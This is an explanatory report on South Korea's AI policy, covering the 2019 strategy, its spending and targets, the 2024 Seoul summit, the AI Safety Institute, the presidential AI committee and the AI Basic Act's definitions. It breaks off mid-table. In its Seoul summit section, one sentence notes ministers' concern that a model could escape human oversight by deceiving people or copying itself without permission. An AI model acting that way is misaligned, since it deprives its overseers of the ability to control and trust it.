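# South Korea's AI strategy and law, from the 2019 National Strategy to the AI Basic Act

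## The 2019 strategy and the money behind it

South Korea has had a national policy on artificial intelligence since 17 December 2019, when President Moon Jae-in's cabinet adopted the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, a government-wide plan of 100 tasks with targets for 2030. Public investment followed in 2020 through the Digital New Deal. In December 2024 the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that took effect on 22 January 2026. The strategy consisted mostly of spending, training and deregulation, whereas the Act also puts duties on companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or science ministry, wrote the strategy and now administers the Act.

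Three presidents have held office since the 2019 strategy. Moon, a liberal, governed until May 2022. His conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, from Moon's party, took office in June 2025.

| Date | President | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2019 | Moon | Moon promises a national AI strategy by the end of the year |
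| 17 December 2019 | Moon | The cabinet adopts the National Strategy |
| July 2020 | Moon | The government launches the Korean New Deal, which includes the Digital New Deal |
| May 2024 | Yoon | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second AI safety summit in Seoul |
| December 2024 | Yoon (suspended) | The National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| September 2025 | Lee | The National AI Strategy Committee starts work |
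| 22 January 2026 | Lee | The AI Basic Act takes effect |
| February 2026 | Lee | The committee and the science ministry issue a plan for 2026–2028 |

*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), in the last row, is the current government's plan. Its slogan is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

In Korean law, "basic act" ("framework act" in some translations) is a technical term for a statute that sets out the aims and principles of a whole policy field, requires the government to draw up regular plans for it and often creates a coordinating committee. Such an act leaves much of the detail, including thresholds, lists and procedures, to an enforcement decree, which the president issues after the cabinet approves it. Ministries then add notices and guidelines. The government can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so the rules can change quickly, but a company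 that reads only the statute often cannot tell whether a duty applies to it.

### How the government built the strategy

Moon announced the strategy before his officials had finished it. He spoke on 28 October 2019 at a developers' conference in Seoul, and the text of his speech opens the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He conceded that Korea was not "the country with the best AI technology at present" but argued that it could catch up by combining AI with its existing strengths, such as memory chips, manufacturing and electronic government. Do's *South Korea to promote AI sector as core industry* describes the speech as part of a wider effort to revive the economy, following a series of presidential events with Samsung, Hyundai and other conglomerates.

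The science ministry had been working on the strategy since June. An annex to the strategy lists 13 rounds of consultation with about 150 outside experts. It names Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the internet companies Naver and Kakao, several start-ups and a number of state research institutes, but no consumer or civil-liberties group. Nineteen other ministries and agencies contributed, and the science ministry set up a bureau for AI policy during this period.

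The result has nine strategies in three areas. Building an "ecosystem" covers data and computing, technology, regulation and start-ups. Using AI covers education, industry and digital government. "People-centred AI" covers the job safety net, and the prevention of harm together with ethics. A second annex assigns each of the 100 tasks to a ministry. Counting the tasks gives a fair idea of the government's priorities, with 27 for the ecosystem, 60 for using AI and 13 for people-centred AI. Two of the 100 concern law and regulation, and four concern harm and ethics. Many tasks are small and specific, such as monitoring groundwater for pollution from livestock farms or bringing AI to fish farming, and some look like projects a ministry would have run anyway.

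The government planned to turn the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution into a government-wide AI committee. The committee would coordinate ministries, inspect and evaluate their progress, track resources and lead public discussion. Ministries would include their tasks in their annual plans for 2020 and report at meetings chaired by the president, and the government would publish the results.

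That last promise has not held up well. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies, and its entry *National Strategy for AI* (2025) lists the strategy as complete, with 2022 as the end year. On paper, then, the strategy ended in the year Moon left office, eight years before the 2030 date set for its targets. According to the same entry, an evaluation has taken place but its results are not public, and budget information is "not available".

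### What the targets were, and what the money was

Most of the headline goals are positions in international rankings. In the rankings by IMD, a Swiss business school, the government wanted to move from 10th to 3rd in digital competitiveness and from 26th to the top five for regulatory environment, with an interim goal of the top ten in 2022. For AI technology, it used an assessment by IITP, a state research-planning institute, which had put Korea at 81.6 per cent of the American level in 2018. The goals were 90 per cent in 2022 and 95 per cent in 2030. Other targets were less closely related to AI, such as a top-ten place for quality of life. The document is inconsistent on cybersecurity, where Korea stood 15th, with a goal of the top three on the summary page and the top five in the chapter itself.

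The strategy's most widely repeated figure is 455 trillion won. The strategy gives it as an economic effect of "up to" that amount, citing the consultancy McKinsey and a Korean state institute. It is an upper estimate of what AI might add to the economy by 2030, not government funding. Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019) changes the wording to "upwards of" 455 trillion, which makes the maximum a minimum, and the OECD's entry lists the sum as one of the strategy's objectives.

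Actual spending was far smaller. The Government of the Republic of Korea reported 1.16 trillion won for data, networks and AI together in 2019 and 1.71 trillion in the draft budget for 2020. The second sum is less than half of one per cent of the 455 trillion, and part of it was for networks rather than AI. Over 2020–2029 the science and industry ministries were to put 1.01 trillion won, or about 100 billion a year, into AI chips, especially designs that process data inside the memory instead of moving it to a separate processor. Korea had 58 per cent of the world market in memory chips, so the plan built on an existing strength. The targets for 2029 were a 25-fold gain in speed and a thousandfold cut in power use. The government also committed to a cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju, with a data centre, a start-up centre and test sites for cars, energy and healthcare, at a total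 project cost of 393.9 billion won over 2020–2024.

Lee (2020), in *Training 1,000 AI Professionals... Establishing a 300 Billion Won AI-Dedicated Fund*, found both items in the science ministry's work plan for 2020, so they moved from the strategy into a ministry's programme within weeks. The plan also included a venture fund of 300 billion won, which was to be partly financed by other investors. An official told Lee that investment managers would decide how to run the fund.

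These sums look modest now. 박 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'* that the science ministry alone allocated 9.4 trillion won to AI in its draft budget for 2027, 84.3 per cent more than in 2026. That is about five and a half times the 2020 figure, but the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the effort has grown, because the categories differ and the draft shows planned rather than actual spending.

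### Approve first, regulate later

Moon's speech also set out a legal approach, "approve first, regulate later". Under what the government calls positive-list regulation, a business may do only what the law permits, so a new kind of service has to wait for lawmakers to allow it. Under negative-list regulation, a business may do anything the law does not forbid. Ministers promised a roadmap for a "comprehensive" negative list in AI within 2020.

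South Korea's regulatory sandbox, in force since January 2019, lets a company test or sell a new product despite a rule against it, provided the product does not endanger people. An applicant can request a quick ruling on whether any regulation applies, a special exemption to run a trial, or temporary permission to enter the market. By November 2019 officials had admitted 156 cases through four channels: 60 in finance, 40 in ICT, 33 in industrial convergence and 23 in regulation-free zones. The cases included a mobile driving licence and a wearable heart monitor.

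The sandbox shows how hard it would be to change the default. Of the 40 ICT cases, 30 needed a permanent rule change before the company could continue without special treatment, and 16 of those required a change to statute. The strategy describes only two cases with follow-up rules on the way. An exemption is quick because an official can grant it, but turning it into law requires the National Assembly, which is not bound by the executive's promise of deregulation.

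The same chapter also proposes safeguards. It outlines a planned framework law for the AI era that includes ethical standards, privacy protection, a duty on the state to prepare for changes in employment, and "minimum protection measures (kill switches)" for new technologies and services. A task force would consider who is responsible for accidents, whether an AI system can hold copyright, and whether failing to fit an emergency stop should be a crime. A general statute on "intelligent informatization" followed in 2020, but a law specifically on AI came only in December 2024. Korean policy therefore combined deregulation and safeguards from the start, and the strategy has no rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

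They first conflicted over data. One task would give companies access, inside a secure facility, to 90 million items of Ministry of Justice facial data to develop a system for identifying and tracking people at airports. In January 2020 the Assembly amended three data laws to allow wider use of personal information. A few weeks earlier, Shin & Kim had warned clients that civic groups still opposed such uses and advised them not to move faster than the law.

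### The Digital New Deal, from budget to dataset

The pandemic then brought far more money than the strategy had. On 14 July 2020 Moon's government launched the Korean New Deal, a public investment programme worth 160 trillion won to 2025. This included 58.2 trillion won for the Digital New Deal, which the government expected to create 903,000 jobs. The central government would pay 44.8 trillion of that, and local governments and companies would pay the rest. A year later the government enlarged the whole programme to 220 trillion won and raised the central government's contribution to the digital part to about 49 trillion. These sums are planned spending over several years, and they cover school Wi-Fi and digital infrastructure as well as AI.

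The best-known AI project was the "Data Dam", which was to collect data from public bodies and companies, process it, and release it to anyone building AI products. It centred on training datasets, which are images, recordings and texts that people have labelled so that a model can learn from them. The strategy had already set a goal of 200 million such items by 2022. The New Deal added employment as a reason to produce them. Jo reported in *Building and Releasing AI Training Data* that the science ministry used the supplementary budget of June 2020 to expand the work, citing its effect on jobs. Labelling needs many workers and they need little training, which suited a government facing a recession.

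In June 2020 the ministry chose 20 AI training data projects worth 39 billion won, twice as many projects as the year before, and 92 businesses competed for them (Joesulgina, *Full-scale Construction of 'Data Dam'... 20 Types of AI Training Data Selected*). By May 2021 it was aiming for 1,300 types of data by 2025, with crowdsourced workers doing much of the labelling (Cha, *Government Launches 2nd Call for AI Training Data Construction Project*). The first large release, of 170 types, followed a month later on the public website AI Hub. Koo listed regional dialects for voice assistants, golf swings, road-lane video and medical scans for dementia and cancer. Only 60 of the 170 types went online immediately, and the ministry opened the other 110 in stages after quality checks and corrections (Koo, *Ministry of Science and ICT Opens 110 Additional AI Training Data Types*).

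The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings on the outcome on 12 August 2026, summarised in MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). The science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024, an average of nearly 1.8 billion won each. Agencies had not coordinated their projects. For example, the privacy regulator paid for 1,000 images of mouths that overlapped in subject matter with part of a dataset the ministry already had. Some public datasets were difficult or impossible to use for training because their labels were wrong or did not match the files. The auditors told the ministry to coordinate projects in advance and set common quality standards, and told the agency that runs AI Hub to maintain datasets better after delivery.

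This is strong evidence about management because it comes from a body with access to the files. It does not give the share of the 908 datasets that was defective, so it does not justify writing off the whole 1.6 trillion. The 908 datasets are also well short of the 1,300 target, although the count stops a year before the target date and may use a different unit. The evidence on jobs is much thinner. Crowdsourced labelling is piecework, so the number of people who did some of it is little guide to how many had steady employment, or had any once the contracts ended. The ministry's claims of 2020 and 2021 were forecasts and justifications, and the audit findings that MLex reports concern coordination and quality rather than jobs.

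The government has since been moving money from data vouchers, grants that small companies use to buy or process data, towards helping companies adopt AI. Voucher funding rose to 265.7 billion won in 2022 and has fallen every year since, to 9.35 billion in 2026, according to a budget document cited by Digital Today. In April 2026 the ministry began its first full survey of the training data that public bodies hold, which would have been more useful before the purchases. Digital Today noted that management of the data was so scattered that even the total amount was hard to establish.

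In August 2026 the ministry released 29 new datasets on AI Hub, built by the five teams in a state-backed project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) reports that they contain about 1.56 trillion tokens, the fragments of text used to measure such data, and cost 15 billion won of public money. This works out to roughly 500 million won per dataset, under a third of the earlier average. Much of the earlier data served narrow tasks, such as recognising a lane marking or a tumour. This time the teams that needed the data decided what to build, which removes at least one of the earlier programme's problems.

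### The 2030 targets in 2026

No evaluation of the strategy has been published, so outside rankings are the closest thing to a check on its results. Four of its targets compare with recent figures as follows.

| Target | Baseline in the strategy | Goal for 2030 | Nearest figure in 2026 | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital competitiveness | 10th (IMD) | 3rd | 10th of 70 (IMD) | No, IMD redesigned the index |
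| Regulatory environment | 26th (IMD) | Top 5 | 33rd (IMD, regulatory framework) | No, same redesign |
| AI technology | 82% of US level (IITP) | 95% | 8th for AI papers, 1st for R&D spending relative to GDP (IMD) | No, ranks instead of a percentage |
| Digital government | 36th for responsiveness (World Economic Forum) | Top 10 | 1st (UN e-government survey) | No, a different index |

IMD has changed its index since 2019, so the first row alone doesn't show that Korea has stood still for seven years. The old index had 54 indicators in three areas (Asia Economy, *South Korea's Digital Competitiveness Ranks 6th Among 64 Countries Worldwide*, 2023). The new one has 88 in five areas and gives AI much more weight (박, *한국 디지털·AI 경쟁력 세계 10위…효율성 10계단 뛰었다*, 2026). IMD recalculated past results only back to 2022, so the 2019 baseline has no equivalent under the new method. Korea ranked 8th in 2022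 under the old method (Lim, *South Korea's Digital Competitiveness Ranks 8th Globally*, 2022) but 10th under the new one, and its 2023 rank drops from 6th to 9th. Korea probably did get closer to its goal of third place for a while, but it never reached it in those years under either method.

In the recalculated series, Korea then ranked 9th in 2024, 18th in 2025 and 10th in 2026. The science ministry attributed the latest rise to its policies and the country's resilience, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026), but the timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much. Korea also fell seven places in IMD's general competitiveness ranking, which is not about AI, in 2025 and regained six in 2026. Asia Economy's *South Korea's National Competitiveness Rises by Six Places, but Economic Performance Declines* connects the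 drop with American tariffs, martial law and the impeachment. The digital index's indicator for company agility rose from 46th to 20th in twelve months, which is faster than companies can change, whatever the AI budget.

Korea's results on regulation are poor, even allowing for the new method. Its regulatory framework rose from 44th to 33rd in 2026, 박 reports, but remained far from the top five. In the year the AI Basic Act took effect, Korea rose two places to 30th for AI policy written into law but fell from 12th to 28th in the wider category of digital and AI governance. The ranking cannot show whether the Act contributed to either change.

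The IMD figures do not directly measure AI technology, the target that most needs such a measurement. Korea spends more on research relative to its economy than any other country in the ranking, but research spending and paper counts do not establish how Korean systems compare with American ones. Similarly, a country can meet its target for graduates and still have trouble finding or keeping the people it wants. Lee reported a goal of training 10,000 new AI specialists a year by 2030, starting from 1,000 in 2020. In 2026 IMD ranked Korea 7th for education and training, but 51st for talent and 44th for attracting skilled foreigners.

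Digital government has the best result. Korea rose from fourth in the United Nations survey in 2024 to first in 2026, even though its score for online services weakened, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026). But Korea had already ranked third in 2018, before the strategy existed. Ministers based the target itself on a different measure, the World Economic Forum's assessment of how responsive a government is to change, and the Forum published its last full ranking of that kind in 2019.

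## The Seoul summit and the national AI committee

The 2019 strategy relied on a government-wide committee to coordinate ministries' work on AI, but a presidential committee dedicated to AI started only in September 2024. By then South Korea had already taken part in setting international AI policy by hosting the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit followed the first AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

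### What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video session of leaders on the first day, and the two countries' technology ministers chaired a meeting of their counterparts on the second. The summit produced three texts from governments and one from companies. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three government texts.

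| Text | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (21 May) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; compatible, risk-based rules; support for AI safety institutes |
| Statement of intent on AI safety science (21 May, annexed to the declaration) | The same eleven | Shared research and testing methods; a network of institutes |
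| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May) | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks from the most capable models; work on thresholds for them |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (21 May) | 16 companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics | A published safety framework from each company |

The declaration is the most general of the four. The statement on safety science is more practical and lists steps such as exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. But cooperation only "may include" these steps, so a government could sign the statement without taking any of them.

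Ministers went further, recognising that a model could help non-state groups to develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and that it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025. China sent a delegation to Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but signed none of the three government texts.

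The companies made the most specific promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it will stay below them. A company that cannot stay below them commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish its framework before the French summit. The commitments also give a role to the government of the country where a company has its headquarters (its "home government"), which is South Korea's for Naver and Samsung. Companies should take that government's advice on thresholds, as appropriate, and share with it, or with a body it appoints, details too sensitive to publish.

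None of the four texts is legally binding. Governments "affirm", "support" and "intend", but the texts include no penalties or procedure for governments to check on one another. The companies describe their commitments as voluntary. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promises but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that the number of signatories later grew to 20, and that speakers at the French summit talked more about the benefits of AI than about its risks.

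### What the summit changed in Korea

The summit's clearest result in Korea is the AI Safety Institute. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reports that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced during the summit that the institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. The institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, describes its work as "in line with the Seoul Declaration" and lists its tasks as leading on safety policy, running experiments and bringing new safety techniques to Korea, and anticipating new risks.

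However, the plan was older than the summit. On 9 April 2024 Yoon had presented an initiative on AI chips with nine technical tasks, one of them on AI safety. An official in his office told Koo that the government aimed to set up an institute within the year and was still discussing where to put it. The summit probably sped this up and certainly gave the minister an occasion to announce it, but Korea would quite likely have had a safety institute without the summit.

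The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported a plan to start with ten ETRI staff and add about 20 more later. The institute started with eight, when its British counterpart had about 130 (Asia Economy, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). Kim Myung-joo, the director, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean companies expand abroad. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around it. Kim had just returned from San Francisco, where the institute joined a ten-member international network of the kind leaders had proposed in Seoul.

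The institute has remained small. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Kim expected a sharp rise in funding for 2026 and planned to use it for more testing. But Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) counted only six people doing technical evaluation in September 2026, against 200 in the United Kingdom and 34 in the United States, and found the institute well behind both countries and Japan in budget and computing power. With six evaluators, the government is poorly placed to fill its role under the Seoul commitments. It could receive a confidential safety assessment from Naver or Samsung but would struggle to check one independently, let alone test foreign models as well.

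The evidence that the summit led to the AI Basic Act is much weaker. The Assembly passed the Act seven months after the summit, but the 2019 strategy had already outlined a framework law for AI. Lawmakers had also introduced 170 bills mentioning AI during the four-year Assembly term that ended a week after the summit, according to a count the national AI committee published in 2026. The Seoul texts favour "governance frameworks" and contain no call for governments to pass laws. Kim said at the institute's opening that he hoped the Act would pass and be compatible with the European Union's AI Act, which suggests that officials were considering the EU law at least as much as the summit. Hosting a summit may have made it more awkward for Korea to have no AI law of its own, but the order of events doesn't establish that.

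### A committee under the president

Yoon launched the National AI Committee in September 2024 and chaired it himself. The Act then made it a statutory body under the president, with up to 45 members. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) lists it as one of three institutions the Act provides for. The other two are the safety institute, which already existed when the Act passed, and a centre for AI policy, which had still not been set up by July 2026.

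President Lee Jae-myung's government relaunched the committee as the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025. Its members include ministers and people from outside government. About 60 people, including the heads of related agencies, attended its November 2026 meeting. Eight subcommittees and several task forces do the preparatory work, largely with private-sector experts. A separate council, under the president's senior secretary for AI, brings together the ministries' chief AI officers, who hold vice-ministerial rank. A vice-chair runs the committee day to day. Lim Moon-young held the post in December 2025, and Ha Jung-woo held it by the committee's first anniversary in September 2026.

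The committee can approve government-wide plans, recommend measures to specific ministries with a deadline for each, and monitor what they do. The ministries still run the programmes and draft the laws, so the committee's influence depends heavily on the president's support. He gave it an unusual early task after a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 shut down all 709 government systems there. Two days later he ordered the committee to completely redesign the management of government information systems, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). The committee set up a task force within two days of the order. Full recovery of the systems took 95 days.

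In Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a privacy lawyer argues that adding "strategy" to the name of the committee, the Act's central oversight body, moved its focus from oversight to economic growth. The name change is weak evidence for this. Yoon's April 2024 initiative already aimed to make Korea one of the top three AI countries, so growth was a priority before the committee existed under either name. The committee's later work gives the criticism more support. None of the twelve policy areas in its action plan has safety in its title, and the area on regulation is called "AI regulatory innovation".

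The government argues for a single coordinating body because responsibility has become so scattered. In the action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회 counted about 200 data platforms that lacked common standards. Three laws covered public and private data, and four bodies supervised data policy or settled disputes about it. Policy on AI chips was also divided among ministries. The state auditor's findings on duplicated training datasets support the same argument. Lim said that many tasks in the plan are designed to force ministries to settle a specific question together by a set date. This is a reasonable argument for coordination, but not necessarily for making the same body responsible for oversight. Moon's government made a similar case for a committee in 2019, and the fragmentation described in the plan built up anyway.

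### The action plan and its money

The committee presented its draft action plan on 15 December 2025, its hundredth day, after about 100 meetings in three months to write it. The draft had 98 tasks, according to Asia Economy's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*, and was open for public comment until 4 January. The final version of February 2026 has 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. The science ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations, the education ministry on 32 and the industry ministry on 31.

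Unlike the 2019 strategy, the plan sets a deadline for each recommendation, and 266 of the 326 fall due by the end of 2026. The deadlines make the plan easier to check, but many are for writing another plan, and a ministry could meet nearly all of those without companies or citizens noticing any difference. For example, the science ministry had until March 2026 to plan how to use the state's new processors, until June for a master plan on data centres, and until December for a plan to allocate processors among users.

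Computing power is the largest investment. The committee moved the government's target date for acquiring at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models, from 2030 to the end of 2028. It also wants the state to buy Korean-made AI chips in stages up to 2030. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) gives a higher figure of 260,000 GPUs, which includes those that Korean companies are to buy for their own use. It also puts AI spending for 2026 at 9.9 trillion won, nearly three times the 2025 amount.

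The draft budget for 2027 goes further, as 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The science ministry would spend 9.42 trillion won on AI, 57 per cent of all planned government spending on AI, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion. The ministry assigned 5.59 trillion won to leading models and technology, including 3.85 trillion, about two-fifths of its AI budget, for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs.

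Another 800 billion won is for about one trillion tokens of training data, about 80 times the cost per token of the 29 datasets of August 2026. The ministry wants high-quality data for a model that can compete with the world's best, so the data may not be comparable. But given the auditor's findings on earlier datasets, the price difference still needs an explanation.

To develop domestic models, the government has so far relied on the competition among Korean teams that produced those 29 datasets. It eliminates teams in rounds and gives those that remain more computing power. Critics say this spreads resources too thinly at the start, when foreign developers are moving fast. After a third evaluation in early 2027, the ministry expects to connect the competition to a new programme for a frontier model, one that matches the world's most advanced. It has also budgeted 250 billion won for "AI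 for All", a service offering the whole population chatbots and AI agents that run on Korean models. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will provide it, and an official estimated that the money would support ten million users a day.

It is less certain whether people will choose these models. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that in December 2026 companies and academics called on the government to create early demand by buying Korean AI. Companies that sell AI would benefit from these purchases, but the concern is fair, since a model can do well in a state evaluation and still have few customers.

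The plan's most ambitious item is a national superintelligence institute, which would work on artificial general intelligence and other technologies that could change the international balance in AI. The committee argued that Korean research in this field was spread across small projects in state laboratories, companies and universities. It asked the science ministry to design the institute by June 2026 and set it up by the end of that year, with guaranteed independence and funds to attract leading researchers.

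### Fewer new laws, seven new task forces

By its third full meeting, on 6 November 2026, the committee was also trying to manage the number of new AI laws. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members of the Assembly elected in 2024 had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. The monthly rate was about 4.7 times that of the previous Assembly. Some of the rise probably reflects wider use of the term, since a bill on schools or hospitals may now mention AI in passing. Still, a company could face overlapping duties if even a small share of the bills passed.

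The committee responded with a "legislative framework" for all ministries. If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can address a problem, ministries should amend that law or its lower-level rules before proposing a new one. They should clarify existing standards for businesses instead of adding duties. The government will legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing law cannot address.

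Defence and national security are the main exception. The AI Basic Act doesn't apply to them, so there is nothing to amend, and the committee will first consider a separate law. The committee also allowed for separate laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

The framework should make ministries' proposals somewhat more consistent, and the committee says it will check that ministries follow it. The framework will probably have less effect on the 477 bills, because individual lawmakers introduce most Korean bills and a committee under the president cannot tell them which law to amend.

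At the same meeting the committee created seven task forces for problems that no single ministry can solve. Ha directly oversees three of them, on superintelligence, international cooperation and opportunities for young people. The other four cover cyber resilience, culture, training data and a Korean "full stack" of chips, models and services. Several have measurable goals. The full-stack group has to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and chips and deploy three services at five or more sites. The superintelligence group has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the action plan.

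### Why the committee rejects a slowdown

A month before that meeting, at a seminar on 1 October 2026, the committee rejected calls to slow AI development, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. The calls were coming mainly from large American technology companies. Ha accepted that advances in AI had increased the risks. But Korea is trying to catch up with the United States and China while competing with other countries for third place, and he regards a safe frontier model of its own as essential to that goal. He proposed continuing development while improving testing and control even faster.

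Part of this argument is sound. Korea does not lead frontier AI development, so stopping its own projects would do little to reduce the risk from the most capable models, and Korean experts may learn to test such systems better by building them. But being behind is no reason for Korea to oppose a slowdown by the leaders, which would make it easier to catch up. The committee's position also does not conflict with what Korea's government and companies signed in Seoul, because the companies promised to stop only if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds.

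The weaker part is the claim that safety will advance faster than capability, because far more of the budget goes to capability. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), published five days after the seminar, reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the president's own party, had obtained from the science ministry. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one. Safety work needs far fewer chips than training a large model, so equal sums would make no sense, and some security spending may fall under other headings. The criticism that accompanied the figures was the closest thing to Korean dissent from the committee's position, and it called for more safety funding, not slower development.

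## High-impact AI: who is covered and what they must do

Because the committee prefers to amend existing laws, the wording of the AI Basic Act matters more, and companies were already having trouble with it. The Act's heaviest duties fall on businesses that offer high-impact AI, meaning AI used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company has to work out whether the Act covers it and whether its AI is high-impact, and both can be disputed even for an ordinary bank loan.

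### Nineteen bills and one vote

The Act began as 19 bills from members of the Assembly elected in 2024. Shin & Kim counted five from Yoon's party, 12 from the opposition and two with sponsors on both sides. The Assembly's science committee merged them and approved the result unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A week later Yoon declared martial law. The judiciary committee approved the bill on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached him, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December with 260 votes in favour. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare.

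Choi stresses in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the bill had overwhelming support from both sides despite the turmoil. That support is less surprising given that the parties had agreed on a text before the crisis began.

Disputes about what the law should do continued after the vote. Oh Byung-il, who directs the Digital Justice Network, a Korean civil-society group, pointed out that the EU bans the AI uses most dangerous to human rights. The Korean Act has no article that does this, and none on compensation. In the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 are on supporting the industry and six, Articles 31 to 36, are on what companies must do, which gives a fair idea of the balance lawmakers struck.

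CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, told the science ministry in October 2025 that the Act and the draft Enforcement Decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It asked the ministry to distinguish clearly between businesses that build an AI system and those that put it into a service, and to limit "user" to the end user. The final decree divides some of the compliance work between the two kinds of business, but a decree cannot change the Act's definitions.

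### Operators, users and affected persons

Article 2(7) divides AI business operators into two kinds. A developing operator develops AI and provides it. A deploying operator offers AI products or services using AI that a developing operator has provided. Companies, other organisations, individuals and state bodies can all be operators, and one company can be both kinds at once. In its guidelines, the ministry interprets "develop" broadly. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the term includes modifying a system enough to significantly affect its performance, and a company that commissions a system may count as its developer if it controls the design.

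A user, under Article 2(8), is someone who receives an AI product or service. An affected person, under Article 2(9), is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects. Neither has duties, but their protections differ. Operators must notify users in advance and draw up a plan to protect them. Article 3 states the principle that affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. If a hospital buys diagnostic software, the hospital may be the user and the patient only an affected person.

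Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports civil-society groups' complaint that the government treats organisations that use AI on other people as "users", which frees them from the duties of an operator. Companies that wanted less regulation criticised the same definitions as these groups, which wanted more.

The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4). A foreign operator without an address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions, set out in Article 36 and in Article 29 of the decree:

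- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a fine for disobeying a corrective order under the Act.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters. The representative submits safety reports, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its duties. A smaller foreign company must still obey the Act, but the ministry has no one in Korea to contact about its compliance.

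Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security, within limits set by decree. The Act should therefore still cover a system with both military and civilian uses.

### Which AI counts as high-impact

Article 2(4) defines high-impact AI as a system that is used in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists eleven areas.

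| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| (a) Energy | Supply of energy |
| (b) Drinking water | Production of drinking water |
| (c) Healthcare | Systems for providing and using health services |
| (d) Medical devices | Development and use, including digital devices |
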